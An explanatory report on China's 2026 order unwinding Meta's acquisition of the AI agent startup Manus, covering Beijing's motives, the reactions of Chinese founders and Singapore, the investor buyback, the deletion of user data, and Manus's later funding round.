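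But the government had started the case long before. The National Security Commission reportedly condemned the purchase soon after Meta announced it in December, and the NDRC questioned the founders in March. Manus was also a poor bargaining chip, because many American officials disliked the deal too. Geopolitechs thought this might explain Washington's mild reaction. According to Index.vn's *China tightens oversight of the AI sector as foreign investment scrutiny grows*, a White House spokesperson promised only to keep protecting American technology from improper foreign interference. Beijing also went through with the reversal after the leaders met in May, when it could have dropped the demand in return for something else. The summit may have influenced the date of the order, but it does not explain why Beijing pursued the case.

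Bloomberg's sources said Beijing was particularly annoyed by how fast Meta completed the purchase. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that a growing number of analysts and executives blame the outcome on mistakes by Meta and Manus. Grace Shao, who analyses China's AI industry, told Semafor that companies were supposed to build a Singapore operation deliberately, not as "a last minute step". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale "quite bold", since anyone in the field would have known it might provoke Beijing.

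This explanation fits Beijing's choice of Manus as a target. Manus left China in July, reportedly after promising to keep close ties with the country's AI industry, and sold itself to an American company less than six months later. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* expects the case to be an outlier, because many other AI and robotics firms with Chinese links have completed foreign mergers, sales or listings without trouble. BISI attributes the difference partly to alleged irregularities in how Manus moved intellectual property to Singapore, though no authority has publicly confirmed them.

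The NDRC also gave instructions to Moonshot and StepFun, which had not left China or been sold. Anger at Manus cannot explain those instructions, and they are the best evidence for Khawaja's reading. Most likely, officials worried about losing technology and talent from many companies, and made an example of Manus because its sale was fast and public.

### Beijing's assurances to foreign investors

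Beijing also tried to limit what investors and founders read into the order. In May the NDRC denied telling technology firms to refuse foreign investment, and state media published several reassurances in the days after the order. Yuyuantantian said in a headline that blocking the sale was "not about restricting AI companies from going global". The Global Times, a state newspaper, argued that clear security limits would reassure investors who followed the rules. Zhou Mi pointed out that China had been shortening its negative list of industries that foreigners may not enter freely.

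These statements do not contradict the order, since a government can want foreign investment in general and still object to the sale of an AI startup to Meta. They are harder to reconcile with the guidance on American capital. The experts Yuyuantantian interviewed said the red line was "actual control", meaning that a foreign investor in a sensitive technology has to file for review only if it gains control of the company. A small American stake in Moonshot would not require review under that standard, but the reported guidance to Moonshot made no exception for small stakes, so a founder who relied on the public explanation could still break the private instruction.

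Shen also said that neither Meta nor Manus had filed for review, although the law required them to. This implies that other founders should file, and it is the clearest advice anyone close to the government has given them. Shen's statement is hard to reconcile with the order, which under the review rules should have followed a filing. Shen may have meant that they did not file before completing the sale, in which case they could have filed later, when officials asked.

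Xu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, advised companies to talk sincerely with regulators rather than try to avoid them. That would be easier if regulators explained their decisions. The Financial Times editorial criticised the handling of the case as opaque and said the uncertainty would hold back innovation. Vagueness can make a warning more powerful, because founders who do not know exactly what is forbidden avoid anything close to it. It may also discourage the overseas expansion that state media said Beijing still supports.

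### Restructuring and separation

StepFun responded most concretely, by starting to dismantle its offshore structure. The Miami Herald reported that regulators had told StepFun and some other AI and robotics firms to do this before listing in Hong Kong, so StepFun was acting on an instruction and not only because of what happened to Manus.

At least three investment firms were discussing with the founders they backed whether to dismantle offshore entities. According to Semafor, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepRoute.ai, which develops self-driving software, were also considering it. Beijing had reportedly told Moonshot, too, to list in Hong Kong through a mainland company. Startups had long seen an offshore parent as a way to prepare for a listing or a foreign sale, but it could now delay a listing, and a foreign sale might not pass review.

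Chen Tianqiao, an online-games billionaire, kept operations in both China and the United States but separated them. He told Bloomberg he had banned sharing information and code across the border and minimized the movement of staff, data and assets. He called the Manus case "a wake-up call for all cross-border entrepreneurs" and said their advisers and law firms needed to be more careful too. Kam reports that Chen's AI startup, MiroMind, distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing's warnings.

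The separation is meant to avoid what went wrong for Manus. If an American unit writes its own code with its own staff, Beijing has less reason to object when someone buys it. But the company has to pay two teams to do overlapping work, and neither can use what the other learns. A billionaire can afford this more easily than a startup with a few dozen engineers.

Before the order, Chinese fund managers had already begun setting up parallel funds, mainly in response to US rules that restrict investment in certain sectors. These funds let American investors stay out of those sectors while still putting money into ordinary businesses. ZhenFund, an early backer of Manus, aims to raise about $300 million for a fund with one vehicle for American investors and another for everyone else.

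American investment had also been falling for years. The New York Times' *Meta Deal Reversal Deepens Split Between China and Silicon Valley* (2026) cites figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, on deals between Chinese companies and foreign investors. By 2024, the number of deals had fallen 73 percent from its 2021 peak, and their value had fallen about 86 percent, from $54 billion to $7.8 billion. Most of the money had already gone before the Manus order, so a further fall in 2026 would not show that the warning had caused it.

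An anonymous founder in China told the newspaper that persuading American venture investors to see a startup as separate from China was too much work. Most founders were staying and raising money locally, the founder said. Some others were turning to investors in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Australia, who have fewer promising local AI companies to back. Homan Yuen of the California venture firm Keymaker VC expected fewer companies to move to Singapore for American money and thought this could eventually strengthen China's technology industry. If most founders do stay, the warning has achieved much of what Beijing wanted, although American restrictions were also encouraging them to stay.

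*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, published in May, says that founders were cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise Western money, but it names none of them. The day after the order, Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that Chinese-founded firms, including some already abroad, expected the order to discourage deals. Founders who quietly drop their plans leave little public record, so nobody can say how many moves the warning prevented.

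The policy also hurts the companies that stay. Asia Society notes that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for AI applications and that domestic capital is scarce, which makes a foreign sale one of the main ways investors in such companies can hope to get their money back. Without that prospect, they have less reason to invest. Graham Webster, who studies technology and geopolitics at Stanford University, told the New York Times that the policy would weigh on entrepreneurs if they could not sell to the companies that wanted to buy them. The problem is worse for application makers like Manus than for a leading model developer like DeepSeek, which was attracting interest from Tencent and Alibaba at the time for its first outside funding.

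### Founders who plan to start abroad

Some smaller startups were instead considering setting up in Singapore or Silicon Valley from the first day to obscure their Chinese roots, people familiar with their plans told Bloomberg. They would hire engineers in China only as a cheap back office. In the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, called leaving early "the future of Singapore washing". He said founders who want to avoid attention need to leave the mainland before they become visible or successful.

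This response could defeat the purpose of the warning. Before Manus left, China had benefited from three years of its work, and the company employed well over 100 people there. Two group companies stayed behind in Beijing, which gave officials something to investigate. A startup that begins in Singapore gives China none of this. It also gives Beijing much less basis for blocking a sale, because every theory of jurisdiction that lawyers have offered in the Manus case depends on technology developed in China or on a company that remained there. The order increased the risk of leaving China late, but also of starting a company there at all if the founder might want to sell it abroad.

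How much China loses depends on how many founders can leave that early. A founder without a product has to persuade foreign investors with little more than an idea, get visas, and pay Singapore or California salaries. Manus's founders had avoided much of this by building Monica and the first version of the agent with engineers in Beijing and Wuhan. Founders with money, reputations or contacts abroad are best placed to start elsewhere, and they may be the ones Beijing would most like to keep. Semafor's opinion column *What China’s biggest entrepreneurs don’t get* predicts that at least some founders will leave after seeing what happened to Xiao, and suggests that the United States could attract them with more visas and funding.

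If a startup keeps a back office in China and engineers there write the core of the product, their code still crosses the border, and Beijing can again argue that the technology is Chinese. To avoid this, the company would have to limit them to routine work, which would leave China with the less valuable jobs. Starting abroad might not satisfy Washington either, since a company with a Chinese founder in charge could still fall under the investment rules that the US Treasury proposed in October 2026.

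### Later controls on people and technology

Beijing has since added controls that apply earlier in a company's life. Press reports in May 2026 said that AI staff at private firms needed approval to travel abroad. By June, reports described wider curbs on foreign deals and technology transfer, and the new outbound investment regulations followed on 1 July. The regulations' limits on cross-border technical guidance could apply to some back offices that develop restricted technology for a foreign company.

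Travel approval, by contrast, restricts people whether or not they have founded a company or handled restricted technology. An engineer who needs permission to travel abroad will find it harder to leave quietly and join a startup in Singapore. Such a rule could also encourage the most mobile engineers to leave China before they join a firm that has to follow it.

By the end of August the government had also issued new rules on leaving the country. According to Quillette, Article 4 bars citizens who endanger national security while abroad from leaving China again for three years. Quillette criticises the rules' reference to China's "development interests" as especially vague. Because the ban can affect only people who return, it makes visiting family or meeting regulators in Beijing riskier for founders who have already moved, and may discourage them from coming back.

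The magazine Quillette argues that the Communist Party wants to stop companies like Manus from cutting their Chinese links and moving to the West. But the rules may have little to do with AI. The dissident writer Li Chengpeng, whom the magazine quotes, sees them as part of a much older tradition of Chinese governments controlling people's movement to control their thinking.

### Singapore's position

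Singapore has much to lose if Chinese companies stop coming. The Financial Times reports that Chinese companies accounted for just over half of what businesses spent on operations there in 2025, up from 15 percent the year before, and overtook American investors. Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei all have large offices there, and some of China's biggest law firms have followed their clients.

Singapore's government welcomes such companies but does not want to appear to help them hide their origins. Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister, said in 2024 that good Chinese firms should come, but that Singapore would like to know "where you come from and what your antecedents are". After Meta bought Manus, the opposition politician Andre Low complained in parliament that the company seemed to have used Singapore's business environment opportunistically and then cast it aside. He asked whether the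 government would discourage firms from using the country as a flag of convenience without benefiting local workers. The trade ministry did not respond to the Financial Times. In July, a minister had left such departures for the home government to decide. That position avoided a dispute with Beijing but offered other Chinese founders in Singapore no protection.

Investors there have started to examine companies more closely. Yinglan Tan, who founded the venture capital firm Insignia Ventures Partners, told Semafor that investors could no longer just check whether a company had registered in Singapore, but also had to judge how Beijing and Washington might view a particular transaction. An article in Asia Times (2026) compares the effect with that of eFishery, a celebrated Southeast Asian startup whose accounting fraud taught investors to distrust reported figures. It argues that after Manus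 they will distrust corporate structures too, and that a Singapore address will protect a company only to the extent that it has a real business there.

That advice is sensible for investors, though Manus had already followed much of it. Its headquarters, founders and core engineers were all in Singapore, but Beijing objected to where the technology had come from. A more substantial local presence might persuade American officials that a company is no longer Chinese, but it could also show Beijing how much the company had taken out of China.

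Kam recommends that Southeast Asian governments adopt a "trusted investment checklist" for AI and digital firms of any nationality. It would cover who can direct a company, including through informal influence, how the company created and moved its core technology, where it gets chips and cloud computing, and whether its staff or affiliates still have legal duties to a foreign government. Kam suggests that a Singapore-chaired working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations turn the checklist into a common protocol. Otherwise, companies could choose the country with the weakest checks.

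If Singapore had used such a checklist in 2025, Manus would have had to explain how its code and other rights moved from the Beijing company to the Singapore one, which it has never done publicly. Officials would have known about the problem before Meta became involved, but they still could not have told the founders whether Beijing would accept a later sale. The checklist would also apply to companies that start in Singapore with engineers in China. Companies that chose Singapore to avoid attention would probably look for another country.

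## The undoing of the sale and Manus's return to independence, May to October 2026

Meta had owned Manus for almost four months when Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale on 27 April 2026. Because the deal had closed, the parties could not simply walk away. To reverse it, someone had to pay Meta about $2 billion, and Meta had to give up a business it was already absorbing.

### What made the purchase hard to reverse

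Returning the money was the biggest obstacle. In a simple reversal, each seller repays what it received and gets its shares back. But Meta had already paid the shareholders, and Benchmark, the largest of them, had passed its proceeds on to its funds' investors. Venture funds usually have only limited rights to reclaim money they have paid out, so Benchmark would have struggled to collect the sum even if it had wanted to return it. Beijing also had no obvious leverage over a Californian firm that had already sold its shares.

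Manus's employees had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore and could move out again, but neither company could unlearn what it had learned from the other.

Less is known about the technology. In April, unnamed sources said that Meta was using Manus's code in its own services and that Beijing wanted this to stop. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) described the case as an example of a government forcing companies to undo technology integration after a deal has closed. It is not publicly known which Meta products contained the code, or whether anyone checked that Meta had removed it. There is better evidence that Meta's employees were using Manus as a work tool.

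### The founders' plan and Meta's firewall

The founders first looked for outside money to buy the company back, and Bloomberg reported on 21 May that they were considering raising about $1 billion. The talks were at an early stage, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. They could have led to a joint venture with Chinese partners and possibly a listing in Hong Kong, where the Chinese model developers MiniMax and Zhipu had recently listed.

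The Chinese technology site DoNews reported a target valuation of $2 billion, so $1 billion would have covered about half the price. The founders and other former shareholders might have supplied the rest from what Meta had paid them, but the reports do not mention this.

Meta began separating the two businesses before anyone had agreed to pay for Manus. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported. It also stopped its own employees from using Manus's tools for internal projects. 凤凰网科技's *Meta开始撤销收购Manus* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report of 11 June, describes an internal memo in which Meta told staff to move existing Manus projects to Meta's systems and start no new ones on Manus. Bloomberg had seen the memo, so this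 part of its account is better supported than the rest, which relied on unnamed people.

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta told staff in a memo to "sunset" Manus. The memo dealt with Meta's internal use of the product, not its closure. Manus kept serving its customers and adding features, including connections to the online shop platform Shopify and the web traffic service Similarweb.

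The firewall was a sensible first step because Meta could build it alone and without a buyer. It also limited how much more the two companies would have to separate later. When Bloomberg published its June report, it was unclear whether the founders' fundraising talks had made real progress.

### Who paid Meta back

Most of the known buyers were investors who had sold their shares to Meta in December. Caixin reported that former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion in August and that Tencent became its top backer. A person close to the acquisition gave a similar account in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), an article in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. The person said that after Beijing stopped the deal, Tencent, HSG and other investors raised money again and bought Meta's shares in Manus, which allowed Meta to recover its money.

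| Date | Who paid | Who received the money | Reported amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 or soon after | Meta | Benchmark, Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and other shareholders | More than $2 billion | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Tencent, HSG and other investors | Meta | $2 billion | Caixin for the price and month; an unnamed source in Lianhe Zaobao for the buyers |
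| Announced 8 October 2026 | Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund | Butterfly Effect | More than $500 million | Company announcement |

The buyback was closer to a resale than a cancellation, because not all the shares went back to the people who had sold them. The main exception is Benchmark, which no account names among the buyers or reports as having returned any money. If it stayed out of the buyback, it kept its profit from the sale.

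The remaining investors then had to cover Benchmark's part of the price as well as their own. If Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had returned only their own proceeds from December, Meta would have received far less than $2 billion, so they needed to raise more money. This fits Caixin's report that Tencent became the top backer. The buyers, most of them apparently Chinese, ended up covering the profit that Meta had originally paid to Benchmark, an American fund.

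US outbound investment rules and Beijing's reported guidance on American capital would also have given Benchmark legal reasons not to return. But it may have stayed away simply because it was content with its profit.

ZhenFund's part in the buyback is less certain than Tencent's or HSG's, because Lianhe Zaobao's source did not name ZhenFund. But Meta had bought ZhenFund out in December, and the October announcement counted it as an existing investor, so it had most likely bought shares again in the meantime.

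The same source called the result a win for several parties. That is fair for Benchmark and probably for the Chinese investors, who regained a company they had wanted to own. Meta did less well. If the reported figures are right, it recovered most or all of the purchase price but lost the product and several months of integration work. It is unclear what happened to the $500 million Meta had reportedly set aside to retain employees.

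### The deletion of user data

On 11 August, Manus told its customers that it would soon be independent again and that some of them would have to save their work. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), it said it would delete data that certain users had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. Manus thereby confirmed that Meta completed the purchase on the day it was announced.

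Affected users had until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August to make a backup. Manus then closed their accounts and deleted the data over two days. From 8 a.m. on 25 August they could upload the backup and carry on as before. Anyone who missed the deadline risked losing nearly eight months of work, which could include finished reports and websites and the instructions that produced them.

Manus did not charge affected customers during the backup period and promised them a bonus when they returned. It notified them by email and inside the app, but it had no email addresses for people who had signed up with an Apple ID or a Facebook account, so they had to open the app to see the notice.

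Manus deleted customers' data and then let them put it back, probably to avoid a direct transfer from a company that Meta owned to one that it did not. Each customer took a copy and later gave it to the independent company.

Manus attributed the deletion to its separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", without naming the places or the laws. It said there had been no data breach. Beijing's order is one possible reason, because the cut-off date is the day of the purchase it reversed. But the order would not explain why only some users were affected, especially as Manus had never launched in China.

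Another possible reason is American law. Justice Department rules in force since 2025 restrict bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to companies with majority Chinese ownership. Those rules could have applied once Manus passed from Meta to mainly Chinese investors, but Manus has not said that they were the reason. The company told customers that it would keep storing their data in the United States and Singapore.

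### Independence and the October funding round

Manus announced in early September that it was operating independently under its original founders. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls Meta's acquisition "proposed", which makes the episode sound like an ordinary failed bid. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang Jie, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, more accurately describes it as a rare unwinding of a high-profile deal.

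The company began seeking funding almost at once. By mid-September several outlets were reporting that it was in talks to raise about $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*, an article from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体). On 28 September Manus released version 2.0 of its agent and a personal assistant called Cue. Cue gives an agent its own phone number and a digital wallet, and the user limits how much it can spend, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

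Manus needed new products because the market had changed while Meta owned it. An open-source agent called OpenClaw had become popular very quickly, and OpenAI had hired its creator to lead work on personal agents. Peng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that OpenAI and Meta were both moving into the same kind of assistant, which made Manus's former owner a competitor.

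On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG Capital, a long-established venture investor in China, led the round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. According to Lianhe Zaobao's source, all of the money was new capital for the company, so none of it went towards repaying Meta.

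The valuation is less certain than the amount raised. Lianhe Zaobao reported a valuation of $4 billion including the new money, which would make Manus the most highly valued AI agent startup in China. China Money Network wrote that the company had not disclosed a valuation and treated $4 billion as the target reported earlier. The figure is plausible because the amount raised matched the September reports, but Manus has not confirmed it.

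If the valuation is right, the company was worth $3.5 billion before the new investment, and investors who had bought at $2 billion in August had made a paper gain of 75 percent in about two months. Meta had sold at roughly its purchase price, so it received none of this gain. The new shares would make up a little over an eighth of the company.

The $4 billion price is hard to justify from public accounts. It is 40 times the $100 million in annual recurring revenue that Manus announced in December 2025, a figure that coverage of the round still cited. Investors may have seen better recent numbers. They were also investing in a very strong market. Peng reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion that same week, with Tencent's backing.

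### Hiring in Beijing, headquarters in Singapore

Manus advertised 17 jobs on the day it announced the funding, all in Beijing. They covered product design, research and development, operations and growth, and were open to applicants in China and abroad. Xiao Hong wrote on the Chinese social network Jike that more than a thousand people had sent résumés within a day of version 2.0's release.

Peng says the company is reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. In July 2025, according to DoNews, a reporter for the Chinese news site Sohu had found only about a dozen people left there and no recruitment. But 17 vacancies are few compared with a Singapore staff of just over 100. Unnamed sources told Lianhe Zaobao that the overseas headquarters was still in Singapore, so Manus had begun rebuilding a team in China without moving back entirely.

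Lianhe Zaobao reported that the company was also preparing a product for the Chinese market, but gave no release date. Version 2.0 is meant for customers abroad. A Chinese version would probably have to run on Chinese models, like the version Manus had planned with Alibaba in 2025.

The change of owners could also harm the overseas product, because Manus may again be at risk of losing access to Claude. Anthropic bans majority-Chinese-owned customers, and Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership, according to the person close to the acquisition who spoke to Lianhe Zaobao. Meta's purchase had removed the risk of a ban. The ownership percentages are not public, and the coverage of version 2.0 does not mention which models it uses.

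"Chinese capital" is a loose description, because some of IDG's or HSG's money may have come from American institutions. Lianhe Zaobao calls IDG an established dollar fund, meaning one that invests money raised in US dollars, often from foreigners. The reports name the company that raised the money only as Butterfly Effect, the parent of Manus, so it is unclear whether this is still the Cayman company that took Benchmark's investment in 2025.

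### The founders' exit bans and the joint venture

Unnamed sources told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had lifted the restrictions on both Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao. Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore and was in Singapore for the launch on 28 September, which supports the report in his case. For Ji, the newspaper relied only on its sources. The authorities had never publicly confirmed the bans, and it is not known when they ended. Xiao's must have ended by late September, no more than about six months after officials reportedly imposed it.

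The lifting of the bans suggests that Beijing was satisfied with the buyback. Lianhe Zaobao's source, who was close to the deal but did not speak for the regulators, said that they had stopped the deal, as they had intended, and that their handling of Manus could be a model for supervising other Chinese multinationals, especially in AI. Reports of the October funding round mention no penalty against either founder.

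These reports also don't describe Manus as the joint venture its founders discussed in May. That structure might have made it easier to get approval for a Hong Kong listing. But the buyback made the plan less urgent by repaying Meta, and the October round gave Manus enough cash to wait. According to one unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Manus would not start the Hong Kong listing process before 2027.
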